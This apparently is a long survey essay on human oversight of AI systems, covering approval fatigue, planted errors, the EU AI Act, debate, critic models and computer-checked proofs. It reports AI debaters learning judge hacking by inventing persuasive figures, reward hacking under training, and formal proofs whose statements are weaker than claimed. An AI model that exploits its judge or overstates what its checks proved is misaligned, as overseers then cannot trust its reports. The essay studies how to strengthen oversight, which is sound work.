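The maze experiments and the X-ray study are compatible. An explanation in the maze task exposes a wrong route because the route visibly runs into a wall, but a highlighted patch of lung or a fluent paragraph can look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A developer using a coding agent could therefore ask it for a test that would fail if the code were wrong, such as an example input with a known result, instead of an account of why the code is right.

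### Fewer approvals that matter more

None of these remedies helps an overseer who has stopped reading. Hospitals have long had this problem, because prescribing software warns of so many possible drug interactions that doctors override most of the warnings. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same warnings. One displayed them all the same way, while the other sorted them into three levels by severity.

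Doctors accepted 10% of warnings at the first hospital and 29% at the second. They accepted 34% and 100% of the most severe warnings, but the second hospital's software did not let doctors override those. The moderately severe warnings are a fairer comparison because doctors could override them at both hospitals, and the acceptance rates were again 10% and 29%. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

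Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, adding friction at strategic points instead of constantly asking the user for approval. An agent could read files and run tests freely but stop before it deletes data, spends money or sends anything outside the company. Each remaining request would be more likely to deserve attention, and the user would have more time for it.

No published trial seems to have tested whether developers who receive fewer requests read them more carefully. Using a rule to sort requests also leaves part of the judgement to whoever writes the rule. If the rule classifies a dangerous command as routine, the user never sees it. Employers could check a rule by having someone review a random sample of the actions it let through.

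### Planted errors

Airports use another method to keep screeners alert. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, then show whether the screener caught it. This gives the screener practice and the airport a measure of performance, which real weapons are too rare to provide.

Laboratory evidence suggests that such practice can change behaviour. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of training in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. For a while afterwards, people kept a better threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare and they received no feedback.

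Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much planted errors might help someone who approves an agent's commands. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous, and that the reviewer has a sensitivity of *d′* = 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If the planted errors look just like real dangerous commands, an ideal reviewer sets the criterion for rejecting a command according to the combined frequency of the two.

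| Planted share of all requests | Real dangers caught | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 2% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |

Planted errors make reviewers more willing to object, but no better at recognising danger. If 10% of requests are planted, a reviewer who handles a thousand requests has to deal with 100 fake dangers and refuses about 16 harmless commands. That would be worthwhile where a missed danger could destroy a customer database, but not in most ordinary programming. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because if designers plant only crude deletions, reviewers will learn to look for those.

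Planting errors would also avoid the pay problem that Yin and colleagues describe, but no one has tested whether planting them regularly improves the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic's permission-prompt study used one planted command per session to measure testers' performance, not to train them.

### Breaks and rotation

European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. Using four months of planted-threat records from an airport, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) found that detection began to fall within the first ten minutes of longer shifts with many bags per minute. They found no such decline in quieter shifts.

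Medical evidence gives less support to the idea that the order and timing of work matter much. In Britain, two people usually read each screening mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with nearly 1.2 million women in which the second reader took each batch either in the same order as the first or in reverse. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, reversing the order should help, because the two readers would be tired on different cases. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reverse order and 0.87% with the same order.

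Radiologists can work at their own pace, while airport screeners have to keep up with the bags on a belt, which may explain why the results differ. A developer with one agent is probably closer to the radiologist, and a developer with eight agents waiting for approval is closer to the screener. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, but nobody seems to have tested these ideas on people who supervise agents. Rotation is also harder with agents than at airports, because each bag is a separate case, whereas a new overseer has to learn what an agent has been doing for the past three hours.

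### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most studies of oversight last an hour or less, so they reveal little about how people experience it as a job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises in a university statistics course. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify the assistant's bad behaviour and write how it should have behaved.

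The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom, but they found the work repetitive and doubted that it did any good. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them, so for two months their comments did not change the assistant. One tutor described the work as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors mentioned the work less and less in their weekly meetings.

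In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface to let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose conversations that interested them, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight reported feeling more competent at the task than before. But the tutors still couldn't tell whether any particular comment had made a difference, because the assistant changed only once.

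The tutors also hadn't agreed on what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this. An interface can show that two tutors disagree about how much help a student should get, but someone with authority over the course has to settle the question.

The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. Eight people used the new interface for about three weeks, and its six changes were introduced together, so the study can't show which change helped. It does identify problems that a one-hour experiment would miss, because participants in those experiments don't expect their work to improve anything and are normally given a definition of an error.

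Overseers who find the job pointless may also find ways around it. Some tutors were already sharing conversations through private channels, harmlessly, before the researchers gave them a page for it. More worryingly, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

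### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Overseers must be able to | Relevant evidence |
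|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Only 12.5% of Schlicker's participants mentioned that a failing AI had become less reliable |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the law names as automation bias | A warning made no clear difference while people had AI advice in Vicente and Matute's third experiment |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations raised confidence much more than accuracy in Hong and Roth's small study |
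| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar | Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, though refusing took one click |

A provider can supply a clear manual and a stop button. The evidence suggests that the harder part is knowing when to use them.

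Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if the same image misleads both people.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

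Legislators said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management.

The law also does not cover many of the systems studied in this field's experiments. The Commission once estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the European market would count as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would not be high-risk under the law, even if it could delete a company's files.

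### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could find no explanation of why legislators named only this one. An overseer who rejects good advice can also harm people, for instance by denying someone a loan. Providers might comply with the clause by making overseers too suspicious.

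Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. But the bias also depends on workload, training and time pressure. The organisation using the system (the deployer), such as a hospital or an employer, controls these. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers have to address the bias too.

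The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but the amended Act only requires them to take measures that support staff in developing that understanding.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision can't prove an overseer was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. Proof would usually require many decisions and a known right answer for each. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten men and ten women apply and the AI picks four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the AI, or may have reasonably judged that a difference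 of one person is too small to show unfairness.

They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as how long each approval took. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as evidence accumulates. The strictest version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias before relying on it, though they doubt legislators would adopt anything so expensive.

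Planted errors could make such tests cheaper by supplying many cases with known answers during normal work. A record of how many planted errors a hospital's radiologists caught would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a signed form about automation bias. Regulators would still have to decide what catch rate is high enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

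### Who gets the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because a government can introduce a faulty or unjust system and reassure critics that a person will review its decisions. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

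In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an overseer with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, who was alone because Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its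 drivers poorly and for not guarding adequately against the complacency that automation produces.

The driver was partly to blame, since watching a video in a moving car is reckless whatever the research on vigilance has found. But the company chose this design for the job even though research gave it good reason to expect people to do it badly. Punishing the driver may deter other drivers from using their phones, but it gives companies little reason to design a better job.

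### Reasons to keep a person

Elish's argument is also a reason to be careful with the most common defence of human oversight, that someone has to be accountable. A person can give reasons for a decision, answer questions about it and lose a job over it. This is valuable when they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, but when they didn't, it is better to hold the organisation that designed the job responsible.

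People also have information that the system lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-protection hotline whose staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller and read the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score. This is one of the better results for human oversight because it comes from real work, and it fits the pattern that people catch errors when they can examine the case themselves.

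A third argument is contestability, the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it. European data protection law gives people the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. A brief human approval may not exempt a decision from those rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

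Decisions can be contestable, however, without a person checking every one. Suppose 1% of an AI's decisions are wrong, and 30% of the people who get a wrong decision appeal, as do 1% of those who get a correct one. A reviewer would then see about 1.3% of all decisions, and 23% of those would be wrong. An ideal reviewer with *d′* = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch about 66% of the errors among the appeals, or 20% of all errors. If the same reviewer checked every decision, they would catch only 10% of all errors and have nearly eighty times as many cases to read.

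An appeal also brings new evidence from the person who knows the case best. But appeals help only people who suspect an error. A rejected applicant may appeal, while a patient whose scan the AI wrongly cleared has no reason to ask for another look.

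## Using AI systems to help people judge

AI systems could help an overseer by pointing out mistakes in another system's work, as someone who knows the case does for a reviewer in an appeal, or by reducing a long argument to something a person can check. These methods rely on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a long time by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes about a minute.

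### When checking is easier

Much of an overseer's work is harder to check than a multiplication. For example, one input that makes a program fail is enough to prove that it has a fault, but proving that it has none takes more than any single input. Checking is easier for a person only if it is divided into steps small enough to hold in working memory, and if those steps show whether the whole is right.

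*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks is enough. One example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as no speaker having two talks at once, and compares the schedule with the records. Because the choice is random, the AI can't steer the organiser away from a bad entry.

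Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements, and the organiser picks requirements to check at random, sometimes picking the same one twice. The organiser always recognises a broken requirement but mistakenly sees a conflict in 1% of the sound ones.

| Broken requirements in a bad schedule | Checks needed to catch it 95% of the time | Chance that a good schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|
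| 10 of 50 | 14 | 87% |
| 1 of 50 | 149 | 22% |

Random checks work well when an error affects many places. To find a single conflict, it would be quicker to go through all 50 requirements once. Each extra check also adds a chance that the organiser will mistakenly reject a good schedule. Zhang and colleagues prove that a person with limited effort can sometimes use several small checks to do reliably what they could not do in one large check, provided that splitting the work makes each check easy enough. Their proof assumes people's error rates, and their simulations used AI models in place of people.

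Results with real people are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to search for it.

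Suppose a judge wants to know how much a charity spent last year, but has no time to add up the 4,096 payments in its accounts. Debater A says £10.4 million and debater B says £9.9 million. The judge asks A for separate totals for the two halves of the list. If A's total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong, and B says which. A then divides that half in two, B again picks the part it disputes, and so on. After twelve divisions they are arguing about one payment, which A puts at £510,000 and B at £10,000, and the judge checks the receipt for it.

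If B had been lying, the receipt would have shown £510,000 and A would have won. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both debaters, as long as each can find the other's errors and the judge can check evidence such as the receipt.

In consultancy, the usual comparison, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot. A consultant defending the £10.4 million figure would answer questions about any payment, but the judge wouldn't know which one to ask about. If the judge picked 20 payments at random, the chance of including the wrong one would be about 1 in 200.

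Sums are unusually easy to divide into parts. Another argument might have a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong, and an honest debater might know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the wrong step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce it. Some disputes also end at a point the judge can't settle, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan is a haemorrhage.

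### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments with human judges were disappointing. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two short rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a long text.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Human debaters argued about stories that only they could read, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar arrangement, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judges, and debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

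In the successful experiments, debaters could quote the story, so judges learned facts they couldn't otherwise learn. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from giving judges evidence rather than helping them evaluate it. Being given evidence is still useful to a developer who hasn't read the code an agent changed, but it helps less when all the evidence is on the screen and the person can't follow it.

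### Debate on unfamiliar technical topics

The largest recent human experiment did not use a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. About half of the participants started with the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist.

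Each person chose between two statements and rated their confidence. One pair concerned whether the supercomputer Frontier became the first public machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second in 2022, or was in a much slower class. The person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy group, a single copy instead argued for one statement and answered the person's questions.

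| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rises in the plain debate group and in both kinds of vote are unlikely to be due to chance. The other changes in the table could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons. The discussions that followed the debates added almost nothing.

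The groups were fairly small. The percentages correspond to about 92 people for plain debate, 80 for consultancy and 72 voting groups, so debate raised the number of correct judges from 38 to 53. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had written the false statements to be plausible and partly through bad luck. A group that starts unusually low has more room to improve. The debate group's final score has a margin of error from about 47% to 67%, which includes both 50% and the consultancy group's final score.

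Combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate gives a steadier estimate of debate's effect. Across these groups, which had about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is probably closer to the effect of debate in this setting than the 16-point gain in the plain debate group.

Weighted voting had the best final score, 65.3%. Carro and colleagues calculated it by combining answers that people in the debate and discussion groups had already given. Individually, these judges were right 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added only about four points and most of the improvement came from the debate.

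Judges' confidence after a debate indicated how likely they were to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An employer could accept these verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but the expert would still have to judge most of the cases. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. One statement they counted as correct was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde flew to New York for decades. The questions were also about single facts, whereas an overseer often has to judge a long piece of work.

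### AI models as judges

If people take a long time to judge debates, developers may want AI models to do it. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, all weaker than the debater on common benchmarks, and got mixed results.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

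The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant, but the other two changes could be due to chance. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them less than it could help people.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for the other three large models. They told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to abandon it if they met strong enough reasons, so some of the failures may reflect confusion about which to do.

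### Exploiting a judge's errors

An AI debater trained to persuade a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge tends to believe whoever gives exact figures, training will reward the debater for inventing them. Researchers call this judge hacking. The same problem arises when a model is trained on raters' approval, but in a debate an opponent can object. The objection fails if the judge finds the invented figure more convincing than the correction.

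Carro and colleagues report that when researchers trained debaters with a weaker AI judge in 2026, answers to mathematical problems became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate produced less reward hacking than ordinary training with an AI rater. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

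Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata have proposed a jury of judges with different weaknesses. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three judges is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. If they all make the same mistakes, extra judges don't help, and a debater that can fool one of them can fool the whole jury.

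The results of Carro's experiments with AI juries fit this reasoning. Seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries made up of different models from 58% to 64%, while juries of identical models became slightly less accurate, perhaps by chance. In the identical juries, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong (26% versus 18% of cases in three-member juries). Requiring these juries to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

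The jurors in the mixed juries differed in assigned personality as well as in model, so either difference could explain the juries' advantage. More importantly, none of the debaters had trained against these judges, so the experiments tested whether juries correct ordinary mistakes. A debater looking for a weakness that most jurors share would be a much harder test.

### Critics that point out flaws

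A less demanding arrangement is to have one AI system criticise an answer and let the overseer decide whether the criticism is right. This helps because faults are often easier to demonstrate than correctness. A reviewer who is told "This function returns the wrong balance after a refund" can test that claim immediately. In Dissanayake's experiment, most of the programmers who missed silent defects had never tested the relevant risk.

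In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read a model's criticisms of summaries noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

That critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into changing correct code. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they must have rejected some, but not all, of its false alarms.

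False alarms matter more when most of the work is good. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious flaw, and a critic objects to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 26 objections, or 31%, are right. The critic still helps a great deal if the reviewer can test each objection in a minute, but a reviewer who can't test the objections and believes them all will send back 18 good programs along with the 8 bad ones.

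Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps AI judges, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model answered and criticised, and the weaker one judged. Adding a critic clearly helped in three pairs, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as without one. A single criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

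In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Those judges also checked the answers much less when a critic was present, and summarised its objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. But human reviewers could easily make the same mistake. Readers of mammograms looked less at cancers that the AI had not flagged, and a tired reviewer may likewise stop checking when a critic finds nothing wrong.

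### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has gone furthest in changing what people need to check. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The author has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant for current research. Its checking program can contain mistakes, and developers fixed one this year, but it is far more reliable than a person reading a long proof.

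In October 2026, OpenAI gave five physicists a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. The proof was 1,147 pages long, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026). Confirming every step by reading might have taken people years.

The proof-checking software Lean could check the steps of OpenAI's proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hard question for the five-member committee was whether the theorem OpenAI had proved was the one it had announced. In early November, the committee compared the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly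 too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a problem Lean doesn't check for.

### Stating the right theorem

A mistake in a formal statement can be very small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when *n* is at least 3. The version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would reveal the mistake.

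Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this kind of subtraction instead of requiring an exact sum, and could then "prove" the statement for every even number from 6 up with the same two primes, 3 and 3. Six separate checking programs accepted the proof. Anyone who tried 20 would have seen the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

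Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Xena describes a computer-checked proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. At 200 lines an hour, a suitable pace for careful code review, reading the definitions would take about 28 hours, and reading all the code would take more than 1,250. Because Lean checks the proof, the reader can skip most of the code, but must know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition.

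People may also assume that the computer checked more than it did. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

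AI agents can also gradually change a theorem's meaning as they translate it into a formal language. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this statement drift in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision, following a shared plan meant to prevent drift. The work also corrected conditions and error estimates in the published human proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations, warns that people still have to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

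### Why most agent work has no such checker

A proof assistant needs a complete statement of what counts as success. Mathematicians have spent centuries making their definitions precise, but a manager who asks an agent to "tidy up the customer records" has no such definition. Two careful people might disagree about which records are duplicates. Much of the task also depends on facts outside the computer, such as whether a customer has moved house, which logic alone cannot establish.

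People can make parts of the work precise. In the earlier example of an online shop, a programmer could state that no customer may spend more credit than they have, then ask an agent to prove that the code always enforces this rule. The proof would give more assurance than any number of tests because it would cover every possible order of events. But, as with a test, someone would first have to think of the rule.

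A critic could help by suggesting rules that the overseer hasn't considered. Rules are easier for a person to judge than code. The overseer would still have to decide whether each rule expresses what the company wants. Most of the misses by Claude Code's automatic check came from misjudging what the user wanted.
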